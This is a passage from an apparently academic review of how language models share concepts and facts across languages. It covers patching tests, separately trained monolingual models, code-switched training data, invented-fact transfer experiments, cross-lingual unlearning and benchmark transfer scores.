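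*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing replacement. The researchers built vectors for recognising emotions from examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. In Qwen3-8B, the score on German text was 17 out of 100 without a vector, 42 with the German vector and 41 to 44 with the vectors from the other languages. The vectors were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96. But the researchers built them all from the same attention heads, which might give even vectors for unrelated tasks a large common component. The model could also reach the same score with two different vectors while classifying different sentences correctly, so a claim of identity would require comparing its answers sentence by sentence.

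### Concepts that are not directions

Everything so far treats a concept as a direction or a sum of directions. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, instead looked for clusters of any shape. They compressed the states of tokens from English and Mandarin text to 50 numbers each and grouped tokens that lay close together. They then took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences and worked out how each sentence's tokens were distributed over the clusters. If p and q are the two distributions, the shared mass is

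M = sum over clusters of min(p, q)

If an English sentence is 60% in cluster 1 and 40% in cluster 2, and its translation is 30% in cluster 1 and 70% in cluster 3, M is 0.3. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the Mandarin sentences so that the pairs no longer matched.

| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
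| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Even in Qwen3-4B, unrelated sentences had 80% as much in common as translations did. GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English, showed almost no sharing due to meaning. The difference between translations and unrelated sentences peaked early, at layer 2 in Llama and between layers 7 and 10 in the Qwen models. Similar punctuation or sentence structure could explain some of this difference.

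These figures suggest that the model represents concepts differently in English and Mandarin, but a constant language marker could also produce them by putting the two languages' tokens into separate clusters. Specht and colleagues measured only overlap, so their results don't show whether swapping the representations would change the model's behavior.

### What a claim of identity would have to show

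A claim that a model has the same concept of "unemployment insurance" in English and Finnish should specify how much conversion between the two representations is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for a task that such models can't do. A claim that the two representations are literally identical should allow no map. A weaker claim could allow them to differ by a language marker, provided that researchers estimate the marker from other concepts and fix it before the test.

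If a model represents a concept the same way in Finnish and English, its internal state for the Finnish sentence should work in place of the English one, and vice versa, at each layer where the model uses the concept. Researchers should compare this swap with one between two English sentences that express the concept in different words. They also need a swap that should change the model's output, such as "sick pay" for "unemployment insurance". If it doesn't, they have probably patched a place that the model doesn't rely on.

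Getting the same predicted word after a swap is not enough to show that two representations are interchangeable. The model should also give the same answer to each question about who pays the contributions, who qualifies and how long payments last, not just similar answers on average. The test needs many questions, because even if none of n independent swaps changes an answer, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred swaps without a change would rule out rates above roughly 1%. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a rate counts as "the same".

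Finally, the swapped state has to work through the model's ordinary computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push states outside their natural range. An average over five languages, or a mixture of German and English features, may be a state that the model never produces on its own. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models. These pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could produce the expected answer after an intervention. On a task with gendered pronouns, two common measures of how unusual the altered state looked were worse than chance at detecting these false successes. Checking whether later layers stayed within their normal range worked much better, except when the hidden pathway used only normal values for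 each unit. In that case, no method they tried was reliable across all the models.

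## Whether training on several languages together is what aligns them

A model trained on both English and Finnish uses the same parameters for both, which might lead it to represent concepts similarly in the two languages. But English and Finnish texts also describe the same world, so two models trained separately, one on each language, might still arrange concepts in similar patterns. Comparing such models shows how much of the similarity depends on joint training.

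### Models that know only one language

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the Goldfish models, small models each trained on a single language. The main analysis covers all 36 pairs of nine languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Each model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. The models have the same design but different vocabularies, training texts and settings.

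The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language and averaged its states over each sentence, with more weight on later tokens. On one collection of translations, the average similarity between two models' last layers, measured by CKA, was 0.78. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled one side so that the sentences no longer matched. Similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and it was higher for languages with similar syntax.

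The common design of the Goldfish models doesn't explain this. Five larger models, which different groups built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged 0.71, against 0.18 for shuffled pairs. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports a similar shared structure in three BERT models trained separately on English, Chinese and French. Stray English text is also an unlikely cause. In samples from the eight other Goldfish corpora, at most 0.1% of lines were English, which would be at most about 1 megabyte per model.

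It is less clear what the models have in common. Shuffling breaks the match in meaning, but also in length, punctuation, names and numbers, which translations tend to preserve, so some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.17 could come from these. When Zhou and colleagues compared individual words with their translations in the same sentences, the average was 0.38, against 0.03 for shuffled pairs. The match therefore seems real for single words, which are closer to concepts than sentences are, but it is much weaker.

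#### Converting one model's states into another's

Separately trained models don't necessarily use the same directions, so Mukherjee and colleagues fitted rotations between theirs. Zhou and colleagues did the same across languages, using the Procrustes method on roughly 4,000 translated sentence pairs. They then took about 1,000 other sentences and found the nearest sentence to each in the other model. This was the correct translation in 88.7% of cases with the rotation, compared with 0.2% without it, which is barely better than guessing. A map that could also stretch and shift the space gave the correct translation in 81.4% of cases.

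Even so, the rotation leaves a large difference. In a middle layer of four pairs involving English, it was 79–93% as large as the states themselves. The researchers argue that this may matter little, because most of the difference lies outside the directions in which the second model's states vary most. But directions with less variation can still matter, as in the example of the grant and the tax, so an intervention is needed to test whether the difference does.

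In their patching test, the researchers give the German model a prompt such as "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is"). They take the English model's state for another country, such as Japan, rotate it, and write it over the German model's state for France at a chosen layer and all later ones. They count the swap as a success if the German word for Tokyo becomes more likely.

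Swapping in rotated English states succeeded 66–85% of the time across the French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, compared with 76–98% for states from the receiving model itself and about 50% for random states. English states without the rotation did worse than random ones. A rotation fitted on whole sentences can therefore transfer information about a single country to a model that was not trained on English.

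The test is lenient because Tokyo only has to become more likely, and Paris can remain the model's answer. The researchers also chose the starting layer that worked best for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the German model's success rate was 80% for capitals but 53% for naming a country's continent. On the continent task, the success rate was 88% with the model's own states and 5% with random ones.

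*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, is probably an earlier version of this study, since it uses the same models and similarity measure. It reports that swaps between models changed answers in the expected direction even without a rotation. The later result is more plausible, because unrotated states were also nearly useless for finding translations.

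### Why separate models could end up alike

Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on artificial languages that differ in their lower grammar rules but have the same upper ones. In a made-up example, every sentence consists of an animal and the sound it makes. The upper rules are that BARKS follows DOG and SINGS follows BIRD. The lower rules turn these concepts into words, and the two languages have no words in common:

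```
                sentence
               /        \
            DOG          BARKS       same in both languages
           /   \         /   \
A:       ka     mo     su     ne
B:      zen     ri     vi     do
```

"BIRD SINGS" is "ka tu fe ne" in language A and "zen lo gu do" in language B. A model that has read "ka mo" can predict the next word in three steps:

1. "Ka" could begin either animal, but "ka mo" must be DOG.
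2. BARKS follows DOG.
3. In language A, BARKS begins with "su".

In language B, "zen ri" leads to DOG, then to BARKS, then to "vi". Only the middle step, from DOG to BARKS, is the same in both languages. If a model carries out these steps in successive layers, its states for translated sentences should be most alike in the middle layers. They won't match completely, because the model must still track which language to continue in.

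The full version has trees with four levels, 16 symbols at each level and sentences of 16 tokens. For such languages, an algorithm called belief propagation gives the best possible predictions. It passes probabilities up the tree from the words read so far, then down to the next word. Doshi and colleagues worked out what the internal states would be if each layer performed one step of this algorithm, and compared them with those of small language models trained on the same sentences. They measured similarity by how well one language's nearest neighbours carry over to the other:

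imbalance = (2 / N) × average rank

To measure the imbalance, one finds each sentence's nearest neighbour in language A, then checks how the neighbour's translation ranks by closeness to the original sentence's translation in language B. With 2,048 sentences, an average rank of 102 gives an imbalance of 0.1. Unrelated representations give about 1.

In both the calculated and the trained networks, similarity peaked in the middle layers and was greater when the languages shared more levels. It also grew with the amount of training data, because models learn the rules from the bottom of the tree upwards and have nothing in common until they reach the first shared level. Two models trained separately on one language each showed much the same pattern as a single model trained on both. Shared upper rules are therefore enough, at least in principle, to produce the kind of similarity that Zhou and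 colleagues found.

In models trained without any mixed-language sentences, similarity peaked just before the last layer instead of in the middle layers. These models seem to use a shortcut that works only if every sentence has a tree of the same shape. Trees of natural sentences vary in shape, and when the researchers let the shape vary, similarity again peaked in the middle layers.

The theory assumes that natural languages are built this way, but it makes one prediction that can be tested in real models. Each layer's state should contain language-specific information carried over from earlier layers. Subtracting what can be predicted linearly from the previous layer should remove much of this information and make the states for different languages more alike. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the subtraction did make the states for English more similar to those for Romanian and Polish across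 most layers. This supports the theory's account of what happens from layer to layer, but it is weaker evidence that English and Polish have the same upper rules.

### Why common coordinates need a link between the languages

The same theory shows how a single model could represent two languages with the same geometry but in different coordinates. Suppose that its states have four numbers:

| Concept | Language A | Language B |
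|---|---|---|
| DOG | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| BIRD | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The model can predict both languages perfectly with these states. As long as every sentence is in one language, training doesn't penalise this arrangement.

A sentence that mixes languages, such as "ka mo vi do", gives the model a reason to use the same code for a concept in both languages. To predict "vi" after "ka mo", the model has to connect DOG in language A with BARKS in language B. It could learn a separate rule for every such combination, but if it uses the same code for DOG in both languages, a single rule covers them all.

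Doshi and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of each training sentence with their equivalents in the other language, with probability ε. Without mixed sentences, a linear classifier trained to recover the concepts in one language never worked well on the other, however much data the model had seen. With them, it worked once the number of training sentences P was large enough:

P needed ∝ 1 / ε

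The model trains on roughly εP mixed examples, so if the rate of mixing falls from 10% to 1%, it needs ten times as many sentences.

These artificial languages share no words, whereas real languages often share names, digits and borrowed words. Such words might link two languages even without sentences that mix the two.

#### Mixed text in real languages

Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained models with about 98 million parameters on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. For some of the models, they used a language model to code-switch the text, translating some of the words in one third of it and about half of the sentences in another third. They then searched for each sentence's translation among 997 sentences, without first fitting a rotation between the languages. Between English and Chinese, models trained in stages on the code-switched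 text found the correct translation 61.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% for models trained on the same documents without code-switching. The alignment remained after a final stage of training on text in one language at a time.

Inserting random foreign words did not have this effect, so the foreign word apparently has to appear where its translation would make sense. Words that had never been switched also benefited, about 70% as much.

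*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found that English and Dutch words with nearly the same spelling were close to each other even without code-switching. This fits the idea that similar vocabulary can link two languages. Code-switching mainly helped pairs that look less alike, such as "answer" and "antwoord".

The code-switching that people produce themselves seems to be much less useful. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on web text in English and one of French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents contained both languages, and the researchers varied which of these they kept:

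| Mixed documents in the training text | Average translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|
| All | 22.3 |
| None | 9.8 |
| Only parallel documents | 20.2 |
| Only code-switched documents | 12.4 |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation. The code-switched documents outnumbered the parallel ones about five to one but helped far less, probably because people who switch languages in a forum post usually go on to say something new, so the post rarely shows which words are translations of each other. In the text that Rooryck and colleagues made, by contrast, each inserted word was a translation of the one it replaced.

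Removing all mixed documents had much less effect on other tasks. Scores fell by about 10% on answering questions across languages and by at most 4% on understanding and reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that the model lost much of the alignment between individual words but kept most of the alignment between sentences. More alignment survived than in the artificial languages, where nothing aligned without mixed text. This may be because the four languages in Shao and colleagues' study all use the Latin alphabet and share many words.

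### How sharing develops during training

Finding out whether a model once had separate concepts for each language requires looking at earlier versions of it. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, did this with saved copies of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers, from training step 1,000 to step 400,000. For each of 200 concepts, including "earthquake" and "unemployment", they scored how well the activity of each neuron, an individual unit in a layer's calculation, distinguished sentences that contain the concept from those that don't. They took the sentences from English Wikipedia and machine-translated them into the other languages.

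For each concept and language, the researchers then picked the 500 best neurons. By the end of training, a typical pair of languages shared 83 of these, about a sixth. Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, since the model has roughly 100,000 such neurons. Most of the best neurons for a concept still differed between languages (the Jaccard overlap was 0.09). The overlap was largest in layers 10 to 17, and most of its increase came before step 100,000.

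Riemenschneider and Frank set the 500 best neurons for a concept in Spanish to their typical values and let the model generate text without a prompt. At step 10,000, with the neurons for "earthquake" set this way, the model could produce Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes but mostly in English. They conclude that concepts begin as language-specific and later merge because a model with limited capacity has to use that capacity efficiently.

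The change of language could also mean that English had become a stronger default output, so it doesn't measure merging alone. Neurons found with Swahili text didn't produce much Swahili at any stage, so separate concepts may develop only for languages with plenty of training text. EuroLLM already had shared concepts at the first checkpoint that Körner and colleagues tested, but it may have had separate ones before then.

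#### Adding parallel text

If links between languages matter, adding translations to the training text should help. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) tests this with four models of 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Paired translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text.

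The researchers mainly measured how strongly the models' states for English sentences correlated with those for their Finnish translations, after allowing for any linear map between the two. The correlation peaked at about 0.7 in the middle layers of all four models. It began to rise within the first 5,000 of about 95,000 training steps. The number of neurons that responded about equally to both languages was also nearly the same across the models, at roughly 51,000 of 132,000.

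Parallel text made some difference on other measures. The model trained without it had 496 neurons strongly associated with Finnish, compared with 398 to 437 in the others, but this could be due to chance because there was only one model for each amount of parallel text. The researchers also steered the models to continue English stories in Finnish and compared the coherence of the continuations with that of each model's ordinary Finnish. Early on, during the first 20,000 steps, relative coherence was highest in the model with the most parallel text and lowest in the model with none.

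In all four models, the number of language-specific neurons fell sharply at first and then rose for the rest of training. So a model can come to use more of the same neurons for a concept in both languages while also developing more neurons that specialise in Finnish or English.

These results conflict less with those of Shao and colleagues than they first appear to. Leino and Tiedemann did not test translation, and their score allows for any linear map, so it can't detect whether coordinates are aligned. Their model with no added parallel text learned from ordinary web pages, so it may also have seen a lot of mixed text. If 2% of its 40 billion Finnish tokens came from mixed documents, for example, that would be 800 million tokens. In the artificial languages, a low rate of mixing was enough when the training set was large. The study is therefore good evidence that extra parallel text adds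 little to what the web already provides, but not that a model can do without any parallel text.

### What joint training adds

Joint training isn't necessary for geometric similarity, since separately trained models develop a good deal of it, but joint training may still increase it. Rooryck and colleagues found that code-switched text also raised CKA between Chinese and the other two languages, so the text used to train a joint model can affect how similar the languages' geometry becomes.

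Joint training mainly helps coordinate alignment, but training one model on two languages doesn't guarantee it. Between English and Chinese, the model trained jointly without code-switching found 5.5% of translations, not far above the 0.2% for separately trained models without a rotation. This comparison is rough because the studies differ in their models and layers, but it suggests that languages with different scripts need text that links them, while more similar languages may need only the words they share.

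Joint training is needed for shared features almost by definition, because two separate models have no features in common to count. Whether a jointly trained model uses the same features for both languages depends on how well its coordinates align. It is harder to tell whether interchangeability also requires joint training. Zhou and colleagues achieved part of it between separate models, but they had to supply a rotation fitted on translated sentences. In effect, they provided the link between languages that a joint model has to learn from its training text. A direct test would train one bilingual model and two monolingual ones on the same documents and run the same swaps in both cases, with and without a rotation.

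The balance between the two causes may also depend on the concept, though none of these studies tested this. Dogs bark in every country, so Finnish and English texts give a model similar evidence about them. Rules on unemployment insurance differ by country, and Finnish texts mostly describe the Finnish system. For such concepts, the common structure of the world should produce less similarity, so any close match inside a model would have to come more from joint training.

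## Whether a fact learned in one language is available in another

A model that learns from Finnish text that a certain company sells bicycles has to link its concept of the company to its concept of bicycles. If it represents both concepts the same way in English, it should be able to answer an English question about what the company sells without having read about the company in English. Facts would also transfer between languages if the concepts were centred on English, though perhaps better in one direction than the other. If each language has its own version of a concept, the model may be able to use a fact only in the language in which it learned it.

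Researchers can run this test on a model's answers alone, but a failure could have several causes. The model may have separate concepts of the company in Finnish and English, it may not connect the company's names in the two languages, or it may store the fact in a form that an English question doesn't retrieve. A success means little unless researchers know what the model read in each language, and nobody can trace that through ordinary web text. Researchers have therefore invented facts or removed real ones from the training text.

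### Invented facts in known amounts

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained English–Arabic and English–Russian models from scratch, with half of the text in each language. They mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". They used a language model to write 200–300 short texts about each fact in each language, in the style of adverts, news items and forum replies. Each fact appeared in the training data about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language, with 128 facts for each of the 16 combinations. Some facts, for example, appeared about 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. They then tested each model with five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language.

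The researchers then fitted a straight-line relationship for each language A, with B as the other language:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

score from B to A = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means a text stating a fact in B raises accuracy in A as much as one in A does, and 0% means it has no effect. In the smaller English–Arabic model, with 360 million parameters, each English exposure raised English accuracy by 0.000490 and each Arabic exposure raised it by 0.00000312. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a score of 0.64%. By this estimate, a thousand English texts would add 49 percentage points to English accuracy, and a thousand Arabic texts would add 0.3.

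Averaged over both directions, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9% for English and Arabic. All three scores are close to zero, and the larger model may not share more than the smaller one, because the 95% interval around the smaller model's 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4% and each score comes from a single training run. The smaller English–Arabic model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, so it gained something other than the facts from Arabic.

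### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these differences could prevent a model from using a fact learned in one language when working in the other. To isolate the effect of separate tokens, Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic with a second copy of English in which every token had a different number, so token 17 in the first copy became token 65,553 in the second. The two copies had the same words and grammar but no tokens in common.

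The score was −2.6%, which the researchers treat as noise around zero. It was −1.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and −0.1% when both copies used the same documents.

The model had nevertheless learned similar structures for the two copies. The researchers compared the copies' embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token, on a scale where 0 is the level for randomly paired tokens and 1 means identical. The geometric similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.68, but the cosine similarity between a token and its twin was only 0.01. After the researchers fitted a linear map between the copies, the cosine similarity rose to 0.56 on tokens not used for the fit. The two copies therefore had similar geometry, but their coordinates were not aligned, and facts learned in one did not transfer to the other.

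The result is perhaps not so surprising, because nothing in the text directly connects token 17 with token 65,553. The researchers next forced twin tokens to have the same values in a fixed share of their embeddings, to partly connect them. They also repeated the experiment with facts about invented people who had common first and last names.

| Share of the embedding in common | Score, mostly made-up names | Score, common human names |
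|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% | −8.3% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 57.9% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 101.6% |

Most of the change happens between 20% and 50%, but the researchers tested no values in between, so it's unclear how sharp the threshold is.

Completely sharing only the most frequent 2% of the two copies' tokens, which make up about half of running text, also worked well, with a score of 59.9%. Languages such as English and French share an alphabet and many tokens. Gaber and colleagues tested no natural pair of this kind, so their near-zero scores may not apply to such pairs.

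### What helped and what didn't

Two common remedies failed for English and Arabic. Code-switching in up to 60% of documents scored at most 2.2%. An extra training penalty that pushed the model's internal states for matching English and Arabic passages closer together scored at most 2.5%. Neither remedy was applied to the texts about the invented facts, so any benefit had to carry over from ordinary text.

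Code-switching did work between the two copies of English, with a score of 71.8%. That fits Doshi and colleagues' theory that mixed sentences align the coordinates of two languages. Arabic may be harder because its words don't match English words one-to-one. Rooryck and colleagues found that code-switching helped match English sentences with their Chinese translations, so it may align ordinary sentences without making new facts available across languages. Nobody has measured both sentence alignment and access to new facts in the same model.

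Gaber and colleagues raised the score with a more drastic remedy. They replaced each Arabic word with an English word from a dictionary but kept the Arabic grammar and word order, producing text like "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". If two Arabic words had the same translation, they numbered the translations ("dog", "dog1") so that a program could turn the text back into Arabic. The score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% in the smaller English–Arabic model, from 5.9% to 12.5% in the larger one, and from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. Shuffling the Arabic dictionary cut the score to 3.0%, and spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters without translating them gave −0.3%. The shared tokens therefore have to mean the same thing in both languages.

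The size of the improvement depends heavily on fitting a straight line to the data, although accuracy rises steeply over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. A logarithmic curve fits better, and with it the English–Arabic score rises only from 0.15% to 0.49%, which means that a thousand texts in the other language have the effect of about five native ones, instead of 126. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters are hard to separate. Both methods rank the main conditions in nearly the same order and put ordinary English–Arabic training close to zero, but the straight-line estimate of 12.6% is much less certain.

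Even at 12.6%, most of the value of a foreign text is missing, although nearly all the words now have English tokens. The spelling of invented names may contribute, but it is probably not the main obstacle, because the score was no higher for common human names (8.7%). The dictionary is unlikely to contain an invented name, so a program would spell it out letter by letter, and the result may not match the English spelling.

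### Why a model might keep its languages apart

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) studied small models, with about 2 million parameters, that learned where and when invented people were born and died. Each of the two "languages" was a set of sentence templates made of random words. They shared names, cities and years but no template words, much as "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown nació en Berlin" share only the name and the city. The models therefore did not have to match up two names for one person.

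The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. Accuracy was higher when the models saw more of the facts in both languages, and the researchers also found two other causes of the variation.

The first is informativeness, meaning how much the language of a sentence helps a model guess the answer. Suppose 60% of the people in Spanish texts were born in Madrid and 40% in Bern, and the proportions are reversed in German texts. Early in training, before the model has learned who was born where, it can be right 60% of the time by guessing the more common city for each language, compared with 50% if it ignores the language. Separating the two languages in its internal states therefore improves its guesses. Once the model has learned each person's birthplace, the language no longer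 helps, but some of the separation remains.

To test this, Blum and colleagues added the same new facts to two copies of a dataset. In one copy, they placed the facts so that each answer became equally common in both languages. In the other, they made the existing imbalance worse. Facts transferred better between languages with the balanced data, even when no fact appeared in both languages.

The second cause is extractability, meaning how easily a model can identify the language of its input. To study this, the researchers used models that process text one character at a time. When both languages were in lower case, a model needed several characters to distinguish them. When one was in capitals, a single character was usually enough, and transfer was worse.

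#### The unification score

The researchers also measured how alike a model's states were for the same fact in different languages:

unification = average over facts of (similarity between languages / similarity within one language)

If the model's internal states for two German sentences about a fact have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and those for a German and a Spanish sentence have a similarity of 0.6, the score for that fact is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. Across training runs, the correlation between this score and accuracy in the other language was 0.97. The correlation was 0.94 when the researchers instead compared the changes each sentence would make to the model's parameters.

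The correlation doesn't prove that shared states cause transfer, because the proportion of facts that appear in both languages affects both the sharing and the transfer. The score is also about 1 in an untrained model, even though that model can't yet distinguish anything. The experiments with balanced data and capital letters are better evidence, because the researchers changed one property of the data and transfer changed with it.

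For larger models, the evidence is only correlational. In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Blum and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 between how many tokens other languages share with English and how consistent the models' factual answers were. But for questions that originated in Japanese or Chinese, token overlap explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

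#### Two different obstacles

How much the language reveals about the content can't explain why transfer failed between two copies of English. When both copies used the same documents, the language revealed almost nothing, and still no facts transferred. The two studies probably found different obstacles. A model needs something that connects the two languages, such as the shared names in Blum and colleagues' data, and training must also give it little incentive to represent the languages separately. Repeating their experiment with a separate token for each name in each language would test this explanation. If it is right, transfer should fail even with balanced data.

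### Real facts removed from Persian text

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used real facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. The researchers took an English model with 572 million parameters and continued training it on Persian. For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. Each model chose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

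| Persian training text | Persian accuracy | Persian accuracy on facts right in English | Persian accuracy on facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without the subjects | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The third row measures transfer. The model scored 15.5 points higher in Persian on facts it got right in English than on those it got wrong in English. The difference was 3.4 points in the model without any Persian, so easier questions alone don't explain the gap. A minority of the facts transferred from English to Persian.

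Facts about famous subjects transferred from English to Persian more often. Among the facts that the model got right in English, its Persian accuracy was close to the English-only model's when the subject had fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, and 46–51% when the subject had 100,000 to 10 million. This is consistent with the results for invented facts, since Gaber and colleagues stopped at about 1,000 exposures. The comparison is rough because a mention of a subject usually doesn't state the fact being tested, such as where Einstein died.

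Oji and colleagues also report less transfer for subjects from the Persian-speaking world (25.0%) than for internationally known ones (41.5%). The first figure is weak evidence because the model got only 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts (21%) right in English, about what guessing would give. The 25.0% is therefore about 6 of those 24 facts, most of which the model may not have known.

The deletion also removed the subjects' names, so the model had never seen "Einstein" in Persian script as a name and had to recognise it from its spelling. When the researchers put the names back in sentences that revealed nothing about the person, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the model may have formed a shallow, Persian-only representation of each name, or that the repetitive sentences may have lowered accuracy. In either case, seeing the names was not enough for the model to connect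 them with what it knew in English.

### Removing a fact from a trained model

If languages share a fact, then removing it in one language should remove it in the others. Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* with facts about fictional authors, which they translated from English into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They counted a removal as successful if a standard statistical test gave a p-value above 0.1.

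Most removal methods failed even in English. One came close in English in Llama 3, with a p-value of 0.08, but its p-value in Spanish was about 2 × 10⁻¹². Only UNLEARN, the researchers' own method, regularly passed in other languages. It finds and removes the directions in the model's parameters that are most important for the facts. After UNLEARN was applied in English, Llama 3 passed in Spanish (p = 0.197) and in Hindi written in Latin letters (p = 0.174), but not in Hindi's usual script (p = 0.040).

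Lizzo and Heck then split these directions into a part common to all the languages and a remainder for each one. Removing the common part made the model forget the facts in every language. Removing the remainder for one language made the model forget them mainly in that language. This suggests that recalling a fact in Spanish depends on both the common part and the Spanish remainder, which fits the idea of a shared concept that the model accesses differently in each language.

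But the facts were invented, so the models had to learn them first, apparently in each language separately. The experiment therefore shows that copies of a fact learned in several languages can overlap, but not that a model that learned the fact only in English could recall it in Spanish.

### Scores of released models

Developers rarely disclose what their largest models were trained on, so the ECLeKTic benchmark uses questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. Models answer each question in that source language and in the other eleven. The usual transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that are also answered correctly in another language.

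Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, point out that this score also rises when a model simply knows more. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time in every language. Its languages are equally good, yet its transfer score is only 50%, because half of its repeat attempts fail. The researchers therefore ask each question ten times per language and fit a line through zero:

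success rate in other languages ≈ m × success rate in the source language

They call the slope m the hardness-adjusted transfer score. If a model's success rate drops from 1.0 in the source language to 0.8 in the other languages on one question, and from 0.5 to 0.4 on another, m is 0.8.

| Model | Accuracy in other languages | Usual transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6% |
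| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 52.3% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19.8% | 58.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% |

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports ECLeKTic scores of about 45% for GPT-5 but only 13–14% for Gemma-3-27B, so it must calculate transfer differently than other studies do.

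The adjusted scores are far higher than the 0.9–5.9% that Gaber and colleagues found after ordinary training on English with Arabic or Russian, although the two measures differ. Gemini 3 Flash scores about 99% on two reasoning benchmarks, one of school maths and one of academic questions. Script makes almost no difference on those benchmarks, but on ECLeKTic the average score was 79% between languages with the same script and 62% between languages with different scripts. Recalling a fact in another language is evidently harder for models than reasoning in it.

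Bajpai and colleagues conclude that the transfer of facts between languages has stalled, but this conclusion depends on how they group the models. When they divided the models simply by the date their training data ended, the median rose from 65% to 75%.

ECLeKTic may also overstate transfer, because a fact without a Wikipedia article in Hindi can still appear in other Hindi text. In the Persian experiment, accuracy was 40.0% after deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, compared with 32.4% after deleting every sentence about the subject.

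### How concepts could be shared when facts are not

The patching experiments found shared representations for words such as "book" in several models, which seems hard to reconcile with a score of 0.9% for facts. At least three explanations could account for both results, and researchers have only partly tested each one.

#### New names and familiar concepts

Training texts mention common things like books in many contexts, but only a few mention the spice Arqous. A model could have one concept of celery for both English and Arabic and still treat the English and Arabic spellings of "Arqous" as names for two different spices. A fact about Arqous learned in one language would then be unavailable in the other.

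The higher transfer for famous subjects in Persian fits this explanation, although famous subjects differ from obscure ones in more than their number of mentions. Gaber and colleagues' test with common human names counts somewhat against it, since the English–Arabic score was still only 1.3%. But the people were new to the model, and the results were noisy because models got about 60% of the questions right before seeing the facts. Blum and colleagues' models sometimes failed even though every name was the same in both languages, so unconnected names can't be the whole explanation.

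#### Small and large models

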